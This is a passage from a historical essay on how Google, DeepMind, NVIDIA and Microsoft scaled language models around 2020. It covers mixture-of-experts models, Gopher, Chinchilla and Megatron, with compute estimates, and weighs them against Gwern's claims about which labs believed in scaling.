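1 + (64 × 2) = 129 billion parameters in total.

If each token goes to one expert per layer, only 1 + 2 = 3 billion parameters are active, as before. Training on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 5.4 × 10²¹ operations. The model would have about three quarters of GPT-3's parameters and use less than 2% of its compute, but all 129 billion parameters must be held in memory. In practice they are spread across many chips, and tokens have to be sent between chips to reach their experts.

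### GShard

The name GShard refers to software for dividing a very large model among thousands of chips. Programmers used to do a great deal of this work by hand, and might have to redo it when the model changed. With GShard, a programmer marks how to split a few important arrays, and the compiler works out the rest and produces a single program that every chip runs.

Lepikhin and colleagues tested GShard on translation from 100 languages into English, using about 13 billion training examples from the web. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a machine's translation matches a human one, from 0 to 100. Their 600-billion-parameter model handled all the languages and averaged 44.3, compared with 30.8 for separate models they trained for each language. The large model had 36 layers, with 2,048 experts in every second layer, and trained in four days on 2,048 TPU cores.

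The researchers also built five smaller versions, the smallest with 12.5 billion parameters, to see where the improvement came from. The 600-billion-parameter model was 16 times the size of the 37.5-billion-parameter one but took only 3.6 times as much TPU time. Adding experts brought diminishing returns. In the 12-layer models, going from 128 experts per layer to 512 raised the average score by 3.3 points, and going from 512 to 2,048 raised it by only 1.3. Making the models three times deeper added between 2.3 and 3.7 points, depending on the number of experts. This was serious research on scaling by the first of the three tests, whether a lab studied the benefits of size.

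A dense translation model with 2.3 billion parameters averaged 36.9. It needed six weeks on the same number of TPU cores, over ten times as long as GShard's best model. That comparison flatters the sparse design. The dense model processed about 1.2 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × (2.3 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations.

According to Patterson and colleagues, only 0.25% of the large GShard model, or about 1.5 billion parameters, was active on each token. It processed a trillion tokens, which took roughly 9 × 10²¹ operations. The dense model needed about twice as many operations, not ten times as many. Much of the remaining gap probably came from the older software that Google used to split the dense model across chips, which ran the layers in sequence and left some chips waiting for others.

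The dense model was better at languages with little training data than a sparse model with nearly the same average score. Lepikhin and colleagues suggested that this was because every language shared all of the dense model's parameters, so those with little data could benefit more from what the model learned from the others.

Google's GShard team also tried training a larger model, with 60 layers and a trillion parameters. They stored its intermediate values in a less precise number format to save memory and time, and training ran into numerical problems. They could continue only with careful manual checking, and they left the results out of the paper because others would have struggled to reproduce them.

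Google ran the GShard model in April 2020, before OpenAI published GPT-3, so GPT-3's results can't have prompted it. Its developers were already convinced that larger models performed better. They called scaling a "sure-fire approach" to better models and presented the amount of computation required as the obstacle.

### Switch Transformer

For Switch Transformer, Fedus and colleagues started from OpenAI's scaling laws and asked whether adding parameters would help even if the computation per token stayed the same. A mixture-of-experts model suited this test because adding experts increases the parameter count but barely changes the computation per token.

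Switch Transformer also simplified the router by sending each token to only one expert. In 2017 Shazeer and other colleagues had guessed that a router must compare at least two experts on each token to learn anything. Using one expert reduced computation and traffic between chips, and in the team's tests it gave better quality than using two for the same training time.

The first experiments added between 2 and 256 experts to the layers of a small version of T5 with 223 million parameters. The largest resulting model had 14.7 billion parameters but did about the same arithmetic per token as the original. All the models learned to fill in missing words in the web text that Google had collected for T5. Loss fell steadily as the number of experts grew, although each doubling eventually helped less. A version with 64 experts matched the dense model's 450,000-step performance after 60,000 steps,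 in about a seventh of the time on the same hardware. It was 2.5 times faster than a bigger dense model that did 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token.

The team then built two much larger models. The one with 1.6 trillion parameters had 2,048 experts in each layer and reached a given loss four times faster than the largest T5 on the same compute budget. The researchers used the more precise number format only for the router, where errors did the most harm, and began training with smaller random weights. Both changes helped to avoid numerical problems like those that had spoiled GShard's trillion-parameter run.

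The 1.6-trillion-parameter model trained without any instability. The 395-billion-parameter model, which did several times as much arithmetic on each token, as much as the largest T5, was sometimes unstable. The team stopped training it early even though it was learning more from each step. Total size was evidently not what made these models hard to train, since the fixes for instability worked on the larger model but not reliably on the one that did as much arithmetic per token as a large dense model.

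Lower loss did not always make the models better at particular tasks. After training on about half as much text as T5, the 395-billion-parameter model scored 47.5 on a set of trivia questions, against 42.9 for T5. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it scored 87.5, against 89.3 for T5. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the gains carried over better to knowledge than to reasoning, although the model set a record on a difficult test of whether one statement follows from another. The 1.6-trillion-parameter model predicted text about as well as the 395-billion-parameter one but was worse at finding answers in a passage, scoring 87.7 to the smaller model's 89.6.

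One plausible reading is that stored parameters help a model remember facts, while reasoning depends more on how much computation it does with each token. The developers said only that the relationship was "poorly understood".

### How the ranking changes

Patterson and colleagues calculated the compute for Google's models from the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast they worked. OpenAI supplied the figures for GPT-3.

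| Model | When it ran | Total parameters | Active on each token | Chips and days | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | September 2019 | 11 billion | 100% | 512 TPUs, 20 days | 4.05 × 10²² | 0.13 |
| GShard | April 2020 | 619 billion | 0.25% | 1,024 TPUs, 3.1 days | 1.33 × 10²² | 0.04 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 100% | 10,000 GPUs, 14.8 days | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1 |
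| Switch Transformer | October 2020 | 1.5 trillion | 0.1% | 1,024 TPUs, 27 days | 8.22 × 10²² | 0.26 |

Switch Transformer had the most parameters, followed by GShard, GPT-3 and T5. GPT-3 took the most compute to train, with Switch Transformer a distant second, then T5 and GShard. GShard had 56 times as many parameters as T5 but took a third as much compute. Even Switch Transformer took less compute than Meena, a far smaller model. Wu Dao 2.0, a Chinese model that made headlines in 2021 for its size, was also a mixture-of-experts model, so its parameter count likewise overstates its training compute.

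Compute is not a perfect measure either. Du, Gunter and colleagues at Apple argued in *Revisiting MoE and Dense Speed-Accuracy Comparisons for LLM Training* (2024) that counting operations or active parameters makes sparse models look more efficient than they are, because it leaves out the time chips spend passing tokens to one another. They preferred to measure the time per training step. For example, by Google's figures, Switch Transformer did about twice as much arithmetic as T5 but used 2.7 times as many chip-days, because its chips averaged 34 trillion operations a second and T5's averaged 46 trillion.

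Measured in chip time, Switch Transformer was a larger commitment than its compute suggests. Google gave it 1,024 chips for 27 days, nearly as much as it had given Meena. The speed-up over T5 holds with communication time included, since Fedus and colleagues also timed their smaller models by the clock. It is harder to say how much more efficient either sparse model was than GPT-3 for the same result. GShard used about a fifty-fifth of GPT-3's energy, but it was a translation model and GPT-3 was a general text model, so the figure doesn't show that sparse models could do GPT-3's work with that little energy.

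Neither model's compute was close enough to GPT-3's to pass the second test. Switch Transformer's 1.6 trillion parameters did not prove that Google had outdone OpenAI, and Gwern was right to distinguish sparse models from dense ones.

### Cheap parameters and Google Translate

Gwern tied Google Brain's interest in sparse models to Google Translate and argued that these models' parameters "do little". *The Scaling Hypothesis* compares them to very large embeddings, which are tables that store a list of numbers for each word or category. Such a table can easily hold billions of parameters, but the model looks up only a few at a time.

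The charge about Google Translate has some support in the GShard paper. Lepikhin and colleagues wrote that they chose translation to test their software at scale, but added that multilingual models had already proved useful in real products. They described their work as a step towards a single translator for more than 100 languages. Google also had a clear commercial reason to like the design. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI computing, finds that a mixture-of-experts model is cheaper to run than a dense model with the same total parameters, though more expensive than one with the same active parameters. Running costs matter a great deal to a free service with a huge number of users. Patterson and colleagues cite an NVIDIA estimate that 80–90% of machine learning computation goes on running models rather than training them.

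Switch Transformer does not fit Gwern's description of Google Brain as too practical for speculative work on scale. Its developers said they wanted to go beyond translation, and they trained it on general web text. Google ran it in October 2020, just as Gwern was making this criticism. That month, Gwern also noted that no lab had followed GPT-3 with a dense model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG. But Google was not copying GPT-3. Switch Transformer learned to fill gaps in text, and its developers tested it mainly by training it further on each task, whereas OpenAI's main result was that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

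It is too strong to say that sparse parameters "do little", though a trillion of them were worth much less than a trillion dense ones. When Google's researchers added experts while keeping the arithmetic per token fixed, the models got better at predicting text and translating. Parameters that one token doesn't use may be needed by another. Google's results also give some support to Gwern's suspicion that sparse and dense models learn different things. GShard's sparse models were worse than a dense model at transferring what they had learned to less common languages, and Switch Transformer's gains were weaker on some tests of understanding.

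### GLaM and the later models

In December 2021 Google applied the sparse design to a language model that, like GPT-3, could do tasks when given few or no examples. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) described a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, of which 96.6 billion were active on each token, compared with about 1.5 billion each in GShard and Switch Transformer. GLaM did better than GPT-3 on average on such tasks, and training it took about a third as much energy.

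The energy saving did not come from doing less arithmetic overall. GLaM did a little over half as much as GPT-3 on each token, but it processed 600 billion tokens, twice as many. The formula gives

6 × (9.66 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ operations,

slightly more than GPT-3 and almost the same as LaMDA. Google trained GLaM on its new TPU v4 chips, which were far more efficient than the GPUs OpenAI had used, and they probably account for most of the saving. But the same sum also means that Google had now trained a sparse model on GPT-3's scale by the fairer measure. Sparse models could pass the compute test once Google made the active part large enough.

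GLaM is also evidence that the earlier work was more than a side project for Google Translate. Six of GShard's nine authors worked on it, as did Fedus and Zoph from Switch Transformer and Quoc Le, whose group Gwern had named as the one part of Google Brain that might surprise people. In about 18 months, Google's researchers had gone from using sparse models for translation to using them for general text, and then for a direct competitor to GPT-3. But GLaM came well after GPT-3, and Du, Huang and their colleagues introduced it by citing GPT-3's success and the great expense of training such dense models. It is good evidence of what Google Brain wanted by 2021, but weaker evidence of what it wanted in the spring of 2020.

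Gwern was still unimpressed in May 2022. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* called mixture-of-experts models "parlor tricks" for saving compute and boasting to people who didn't understand the parameter counts. Gwern conceded that they might become useful in models that handled many kinds of data, since it made little sense to run the same weights over video and computer code, but doubted that a router sending tokens to separate sub-models was the right way to do it.

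The design has since become standard. By April 2026, every leading model with downloadable weights used a mixture of experts, according to Digital Applied (2026), a technology consultancy. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the same as the largest Switch Transformer, but it uses 49 billion of them on each token, over 30 times as many as the Switch Transformer did. Companies that keep their weights private seldom publish such details, so it is harder to know how many of the very best models use the design.

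In 2025, Gwern added a note to the 2022 essay saying that the doubts about routing had been correct. According to the note, the best models had come to activate many small experts alongside a dense core, and were "scarcely recognizable" as relatives of Switch Transformer.

Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes a version of Gemma 4, Google's open model from 2026, with 25.2 billion parameters, about 3.8 billion of them active. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 128 small experts, and every token uses eight of them plus an always-active shared expert. This is very different from sending each token to a single large expert, and the shared expert partly addresses the worry that experts cannot learn from one another's tokens. But a router still scores the experts, picks the best few and leaves the others idle, which is the basic idea of GShard and Switch Transformer. Gwern's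 note is therefore fair about the details but overstates the break with those models.

Gemma 4 also comes in a dense version with 31 billion parameters, which scores 85.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 82.6 for the sparse version. On a set of very hard science questions, the scores are 84.3 and 82.3. The sparse version gets these results using roughly an eighth as many parameters on each token. Each parameter still seems to contribute a little more in a dense model, as Gwern thought, but a company that has to pay for every token may reasonably prefer the sparse version.

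Mixture-of-experts became one of the main ways to make scaling affordable, and was therefore not a distraction from it in the long run. Shazeer, who co-wrote the GShard and Switch Transformer papers, later became a technical leader of Google's Gemini models, according to Google Research's *Noam Shazeer*. In 2020, though, Google Brain was using the technique mainly to get more parameters without more computation, even though Google could easily have afforded both. OpenAI had taken the more expensive approach with GPT-3, and Google did not put a comparable amount of compute into a sparse model until GLaM.

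## Gopher: DeepMind's unannounced model of 2020

In the last weeks of 2020, DeepMind trained Gopher, a dense language model that, at 280 billion parameters, was larger than GPT-3. DeepMind did not announce it until 8 December 2021, in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021). *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) described how DeepMind had built it. DeepMind was preparing to train Gopher while Gwern was still revising an argument that DeepMind's theory of intelligence would keep it from putting its resources into one enormous text predictor.

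### Work that began before GPT-3

Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, moved to DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019. At OpenAI he had worked on ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, who may recognize a flaw when an opponent points it out, even if the judge would have missed it alone. Other schemes break a hard task into smaller and smaller pieces until a person can check each one. All of them need an AI that can follow a human discussion, so safety researchers had a reason to want much better language models.

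Irving later told a researcher studying the spread of models like GPT-3 that people who went on to work on Gopher had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, because they wanted the models for schemes of this kind. But he said that "GPT-3 did add an organizational push."

The Gopher paper (Rae et al.) supports Irving's account of the motive. It calls language models a powerful tool for developing safe AI and describes this as a central motivation of the work. A company announcing a very large model has an obvious interest in saying so, but Irving had published the debate proposal in 2018, so he did not invent the reason afterwards.

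Both sides of the 2020 argument can use Irving's statement. Some DeepMind researchers were making language models bigger roughly half a year before OpenAI announced GPT-3, which counts against Gwern. They can't have got the idea from the GPT-3 paper or an essay about it.

The qualification supports Gwern's claim, which was about the institution. If the project needed an organisational push, a group of researchers wanted large models before the institution fully supported them. Irving did not say how big the group's models were before the push, or whether it brought them chips, staff or just permission. He also did not say whether by GPT-3 he meant the paper, the excitement of that summer, or earlier news from former colleagues. The researcher he wrote to guessed that GPT-3 had brought DeepMind's work forward by about six months, with a very wide margin of error.

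The early start is also weaker evidence of belief in the scaling hypothesis than it first appears. A researcher could want a large language model for debate just because they think bigger models follow arguments better. The work also started just after someone arrived from OpenAI, which was about to publish the scaling laws. Staff who left OpenAI could bring its confidence in scale to other labs well before anyone wrote about it publicly.

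### Six models and four TPU pods

Gopher's training text came from MassiveText, a collection that DeepMind assembled over several months of 2020. The Wikipedia articles came from an October copy of the site, and DeepMind gathered the web pages and code in November. The collection holds 2.35 billion documents, or about 2.35 trillion tokens. DeepMind trained Gopher on only 300 billion of those tokens, the same number as GPT-3. Nearly half came from web pages DeepMind selected and 27% from books, compared with 16% from books for GPT-3.

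The team put a lot of work into cleaning the text, removing pages with too much repetition, near-copies of other documents, and documents that closely matched the tests they planned to use. In smaller experiments, successive rounds of cleaning improved the models' later performance.

Rae and colleagues trained six models, with 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. They trained all six on the same mixture of text for the same number of tokens, so differences in scores come mainly from size. This meets the research test of studying what scale improves. But Gopher, the largest, is 39 times as big as the next model down, so the results show how much scores improved between those two sizes but not at what size the gains arrived.

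The largest model was far too big for any one chip. DeepMind stored each parameter in two bytes, and the training method kept two running averages per parameter, at four bytes each, to decide how to adjust it. That makes

(2 + 8) × (2.8 × 10¹¹) = 2.8 × 10¹² bytes,

or about 2.5 tebibytes. A core of the TPUs that DeepMind used has 16 gibibytes of memory, so it would take 160 cores just to hold these numbers, before doing any work with them.

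DeepMind used 4,096 TPUs, or four full pods of 1,024 chips each. Chips within a pod exchange data quickly, so the team split the arithmetic of each layer among them and had different groups of chips work on different pieces of text. Connections between pods are slower, so there the team used pipelining, in which each stage of the machine holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. Some stages sit idle while they wait for others, and pipelining took up about 9% of the chips' time.

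Memory was still so tight that the chips discarded many intermediate results and recomputed them when needed, a technique called rematerialisation. This took 17% of the chips' time, and the researchers described it as an immense tax on the model.

The usual formula puts Gopher's training compute at

6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations,

about 1.6 times GPT-3's. In their appendix on compute, Rae and colleagues report 6.31 × 10²³. Their figure includes the repeated arithmetic, which they say adds a third. Taking that out leaves 4.7 × 10²³, close to the formula's result. The lower numbers are the right ones to set beside the other models in this comparison, because the formula ignores repeated work for all of them.

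Training took 920 hours, a little over 38 days, in Google's data centre in the US state of Georgia. It used about 157,000 chip-days, five times as many as Meena and more than two and a half times as many as LaMDA, and all three models were trained on the same generation of TPU. The reported numbers are also consistent, since they imply that each chip averaged about 47 trillion operations a second, almost the same speed as Google had reached with T5.

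By the end of 2020, DeepMind had therefore passed the second test, using close to GPT-3's compute on one model. It probably did so before Google Brain, whose LaMDA run most likely came a few months later. The two labs had some contact, since three people who worked on Gopher's training software were at Google at the time.

DeepMind stored Gopher's parameters in a low-precision number format, and many of the adjustments during training were too small to register. The researchers discovered afterwards that whole layers had hardly changed for long stretches, which made the finished model worse. Tests on a model with 417 million parameters showed that keeping a more precise copy of the parameters would have solved the problem. DeepMind did not train Gopher again because it would have cost too much.

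### What the extra size improved

Rae and colleagues tested the models on 152 tasks. Gopher beat the best published result from other language models on 100 of the 124 tasks for which such results existed. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2021) noted that Gopher achieved this despite being smaller than some of its rivals, and that it did particularly well on specialised questions in science and the humanities.

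One of the broadest tests was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects from chemistry to law. Gopher scored 60.0%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3, an estimated 89.8% for human experts and 25% for guessing. On reading-comprehension questions from high-school exams, Gopher scored 71.6% and GPT-3 scored 46.8%. DeepMind's own 7.1-billion-parameter model, trained on the same text as Gopher, scored 30.6% on those questions, so the data alone can't explain Gopher's result.

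Comparing Gopher with the smaller models in its family is the best way to measure the effect of scale. On 79 of the 152 tasks, Gopher did more than 25% better, in relative terms, than the best smaller model. It improved by less on 57 and not at all on 16. The biggest gains were in medicine, science, technology, social science and the humanities, where knowing many facts helps.

Scale helped much less with mathematics and logic. Gopher did worse than smaller models on tests of abstract algebra, high-school mathematics and the order of events. Gains on common-sense questions were also modest, partly because the smaller models were already good at them. When checking claims without evidence to consult, Gopher was better than smaller models at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling false claims from those nobody could settle. The researchers concluded that it had learned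 more facts without gaining a deeper understanding of misinformation.

Rae and colleagues thought it unlikely that scale alone would produce a breakthrough in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. Their tests put reasoning at a disadvantage, because on nearly all the tasks a model had to choose among given answers straight away, without writing out any working. Later language models became very good at mathematics, partly because developers let them work through problems in steps. The remark is still useful as a record of what DeepMind believed in 2021, because the people who made it had just trained one of the largest models in the world.

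When given the start of an offensive passage, the larger Gopher models were more likely to continue it with offensive text, although they were also better at recognising such text when asked to. In conversation, instructions to be polite and respectful largely removed the tendency to produce it.

### What outsiders could see

Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* on 26 October 2020 that no dense model since GPT-3 had passed Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters. This was true of the models that labs had announced, but DeepMind had already been collecting text for months. Rae and colleagues say they trained Gopher in November and December. The run took 920 hours, so it must have begun between 1 and 23 November to fit within those two months. DeepMind therefore started training a model 16 times the size of Turing-NLG within four weeks of Gwern's remark, and perhaps within one week.

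The paper's model card, a standard summary sheet for a trained model, is dated December 2020. Nothing about Gopher reached the public for another 12 months.

| Date | Inside DeepMind | What people outside could see |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Irving arrives from OpenAI; colleagues start scaling up language models soon afterwards | GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters |
| May 2020 | The scale-up is under way; GPT-3 adds an organisational push | OpenAI announces GPT-3 |
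| 26 October 2020 | Researchers are collecting MassiveText | Gwern notes that no new dense model has passed 17 billion parameters |
| November–December 2020 | Gopher trains on 4,096 TPUs | No sign of the project |
| Mid-2021 | Gopher has existed for at least five months | Gwern writes that nobody who matters at the big companies truly believes in scaling |
| September 2021 | Gopher is nine months old | Forecasters expect scores like Gopher's between June 2022 and June 2023 |
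| 8 December 2021 | DeepMind announces Gopher | The paper and its results |

Gwern made the 2021 comment in a LessWrong reply, some time after Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, raised its first $124 million that May. He wrote that the year since GPT-3 had brought "some imitation and catchup" but no model much bigger than GPT-3. He thought this was because "no one at relevant corporations truly believes in scaling" or wants to pay for it.

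Gopher weakens that comment less than the earlier one. In October 2020 Gwern took the silence as a sign that other labs were dismissing scale, and DeepMind was about to prove that wrong. By 2021 he had raised his standard to another jump like the hundredfold one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and Gopher was only 1.6 times as big as GPT-3. Had he known about it, he could fairly have called it catching up.

Gwern's explanation for the lack of a larger jump is less convincing. He argued that GPT-3 had used up what an ordinary industrial research budget could buy, and that the next step would need a vastly larger budget, though still only about a tenth of what a failed drug candidate costs. That was a lot of money for a computer science department, so a company could believe in scaling and still hesitate to spend it. Gwern also complained that OpenAI was resting on its laurels and turning into a software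 business. If OpenAI did not make a larger jump in 2021 either, the lack of one at other labs cannot show that only OpenAI believed in scaling.

Like Gwern, who had underestimated DeepMind's interest in scaling, forecasters relied on published results and underestimated the pace of progress. In a competition with cash prizes, 73 people predicted how well the best AI system would do on MMLU. In September 2021, their average forecast was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. DeepMind had already had a model that could score 60.0% since December 2020.

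Gwern's own rule of thumb, which assumed a publication lag of at least six months, should have suggested caution. Gopher's lag was twice that minimum. Some readers suggested in July 2020 that Google or DeepMind might already have a secret GPT-3. There was probably no such model yet, but they were right that the labs' silence proved little.

If testing a model and writing a paper takes perhaps three months, DeepMind held Gopher back for about nine months of the year. The reasons are partly guesswork. The evaluation was unusually large, and the researchers were still adding to it in the autumn of 2021, when they compared Gopher with a model that NVIDIA and Microsoft had announced that October. DeepMind also published the Gopher paper together with a study of the harms language models can cause and another on letting a model look up text as it writes, so the Gopher paper may have had to wait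 for the others.

A lab may also keep quiet on purpose. Somebody at OpenAI told an academic that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months, partly because it was concerned about speeding up the race to general AI, and had worried the whole time that a rival would publish first. The researcher who corresponded with Irving also had the impression that such delays were not uncommon. This doesn't prove that DeepMind acted for the same reasons, but it does mean that people should not have inferred from a year's silence what such a lab was or wasn't researching.

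### What DeepMind's leaders believed

Gwern's "weak scaling hypothesis" was a guess about how Hassabis thought, based on DeepMind's publications and its interest in neuroscience. A model like Gopher fits that guess better than it fits Gwern's conclusion, because the guess was that DeepMind would pay for scale once a design justified it. By the summer of 2020 OpenAI had shown that the transformer was such a design. DeepMind could train one on four TPU pods for six weeks without changing its view of how much else intelligence required.

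In the same spirit, the Gopher paper presents language models as "an ingredient towards intelligence", and its list of intended uses for Gopher includes studying how strong language models can contribute to artificial general intelligence. Rae and colleagues expected more efficient designs to replace the plain transformer. Jack Rae led the work and Hassabis is listed as a research adviser, so both put their names to this position. It gives scale a large role but, unlike the strong scaling hypothesis, doesn't treat it as the whole answer.

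Shane Legg's view of scaling in 2020 is less clear. He isn't among the Gopher paper's 80 authors. In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern supposed that Legg still expected general AI in about 2028 because computing power was growing, but Gwern was inferring this from what Legg had said in 2009 and 2018. The Gopher paper's introduction does cite a 2007 article by Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on the connection between intelligence and compression. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, so someone who sees compression as close to intelligence has a reason to take text prediction seriously. The article shows that Legg was interested in the idea by 2007, but not how much he wanted DeepMind to spend on it in 2020.

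More is known about Hassabis because of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. Mallaby talked to him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a fellow. He reports that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as led by engineers, "all brute force and no intelligence". *Book review*, a LessWrong post, quotes this passage and adds the reviewer's own judgement that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws in about 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result.

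Mallaby's account supports Gwern's picture of Hassabis's attitude well, and Mallaby had unusual access to him. It is less helpful on the timing. Mallaby is contrasting the two labs' cultures and explaining why Ilya Sutskever liked a company that revered its engineers, so the scorn may belong mainly to OpenAI's early years. Hassabis could also have looked down on a rival's method and then approved a large project that used it after seeing the results. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese retrospective, likewise says Hassabis undervalued language models while Sutskever bet on the transformer, but it draws on biographies and documentaries about Hassabis, so it adds little independent evidence.

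The publisher's summary of Mallaby's book says DeepMind never saw large language models as the one path to general AI and was blindsided by ChatGPT in 2022. But DeepMind had already turned Gopher into a chatbot. The researchers wrote a prompt describing a helpful, polite assistant and found that the model could hold a conversation on cell biology, with some errors. They then trained another version on dialogue, and people who compared the two in 1,400 ratings showed no overall preference. The researchers meant the model for DeepMind's own researchers and had no plans to let the public use it. DeepMind failed to foresee how much people would want to talk to such a system, which doesn't mean it had neglected scale.

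The evidence is mixed on the third test, whether leaders made scaling a priority. Gopher had project managers, staff who managed its computing resources and a very long list of contributors, though many of them worked on testing the model rather than training it. It was plainly more than a side project. But DeepMind did not then build a much larger model, which a lab would have done if it thought size was nearly everything. Its researchers instead looked for ways to get more out of the same compute. One result was a 7-billion-parameter model that searched a store of text as it wrote and predicted text about as well as GPT-3, with less than a tenth of the training compute.

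### Chinchilla

The most important result of that search came in March 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann, who had helped design Gopher, and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The paper revisited the question OpenAI had answered in January 2020: with a fixed amount of compute, how big should a model be, and how much text should it be trained on?

The researchers trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they trained models of different sizes with the same amount of compute. The small models had too few parameters to make full use of the text they were trained on, and the large ones used up the compute on too little text, so a size in between performed best. The researchers repeated this with nine compute budgets, which showed how the best size grew with compute.

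OpenAI had found that with ten times the compute, a lab should make its model about 5.4 times bigger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to how OpenAI had measured short training runs. A training program makes ever smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. OpenAI had often used readings from partway through a longer run, before this drop, in place of results from short runs. This made training on less text look worse than it was.

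Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The first number is the loss that would remain however good the model was, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters and the third is the penalty for too little text. For Gopher the formula gives

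1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99.

Almost all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little data. DeepMind had followed OpenAI's example and trained it on about one token per parameter, and GPT-3 had the same weakness.

To test the idea, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It was a quarter of Gopher's size and read more than four times as much text. By the usual formula this took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, which the researchers treated as the same budget as Gopher's. The predicted loss is

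1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher and GPT-3 on most tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, already above what the forecasters had expected for June 2023. Because it was smaller than both models, it was also cheaper to run.

DeepMind probably did not dismiss scaling, since it trained 400 models to find out exactly how it worked. But Hoffmann and colleagues published nearly two years after GPT-3, so their experiments are weak evidence of what DeepMind thought in the summer of 2020. Chinchilla also used roughly as much compute as DeepMind had already used for Gopher, so it is stronger evidence that DeepMind wanted to understand scaling than that it was ready to use much more compute. Google Brain took that step with PaLM, which it announced a month after Chinchilla and trained with about four times as much compute.

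## Megatron and Turing-NLG: NVIDIA and Microsoft

DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year, but NVIDIA and Microsoft announced each of their large language models as a record and released much of the software behind it for free. NVIDIA makes the graphics processors (GPUs) that most labs outside Google use to train their models. In 2019 it trained Megatron-LM, which has 8.3 billion parameters. Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, which has 17 billion, on 10 February 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020). In October 2021 the two companies presented a joint model, Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3.

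Gwern had already used Turing-NLG as evidence in the 2020 argument, and the LessWrong commenter who disagreed with him had used both of the earlier models.

### Splitting a model across chips

Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper that they later revised, worked out the requirement for GPT-2. Its 1.5 billion parameters fill only 3 gigabytes at two bytes each, yet a GPU with 32 gigabytes could not train it. For each parameter, the training program also stores a gradient, which shows how to adjust the parameter (two bytes), a more precise copy of the parameter (four bytes) and two running averages based on past gradients (four bytes each). That makes

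2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes per parameter,

or 24 gigabytes for GPT-2. The intermediate results of the calculation need about 8 gigabytes more, even if the program throws most of them away and recomputes them later.

The simplest way to use many chips is data parallelism. Every chip holds the whole model and works on different text, and the chips combine their gradients so that all the copies stay identical. This speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each chip needs, so GPUs of 2019 ran out of memory above about 1.4 billion parameters.

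Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, got past that limit at NVIDIA by splitting each layer among several chips, a method called tensor parallelism. The feed-forward network in a transformer layer multiplies its input X by a table of parameters A, applies a nonlinear function f, and multiplies the result by a second table B:

output = f(XA) × B

The function in the middle makes the calculation hard to split. If each chip computed only part of every sum in XA, the chips would have to add their parts before applying f. For example, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone gives 1 when applied to 3 + (−2). Applied to 3 and −2 separately, it gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Shoeybi and colleagues therefore gave each chip complete columns of A, so that it could finish its own sums and apply f without waiting for the others. Each chip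 then multiplied its results by the matching rows of B, and the chips added their outputs once at the end. The team did this with a few additions to ordinary transformer code.

NVIDIA split the 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron model across eight GPUs and ran 64 copies, using 512 GPUs in all. On average, each GPU worked 76% as fast as a single GPU training a small model. Megatron lowered the best perplexity on a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text from 15.8 to 10.8.

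Shoeybi and colleagues also studied how size affected BERT, a model for understanding text that Google had released in 2018. Larger versions did worse than smaller ones until the team rearranged the parts of each layer. After that, accuracy rose with size up to 3.9 billion parameters, the largest version they tried. Like Google with T5, NVIDIA was studying the effect of size before OpenAI published its scaling laws.

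Tensor parallelism works best inside one server, because the chips have to exchange results in every layer and connections between servers are slower than those inside one. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used NVIDIA's software to split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, each GPU ran at less than 5% of its maximum speed.

Between servers it is better to use pipelining, as DeepMind did between pods for Gopher. To reduce the waiting, the program cuts every batch of text into smaller microbatches, so that one stage can start on the next microbatch while a later stage works on the previous one. The later stages still have nothing to do at the start of a batch, until the first microbatch reaches them. They are idle again at the end, because the program calculates the gradients from the last layer back to the first, so the first stage is the last to finish. With p stages and m microbatches,

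idle time ÷ useful time = (p − 1) ÷ m.

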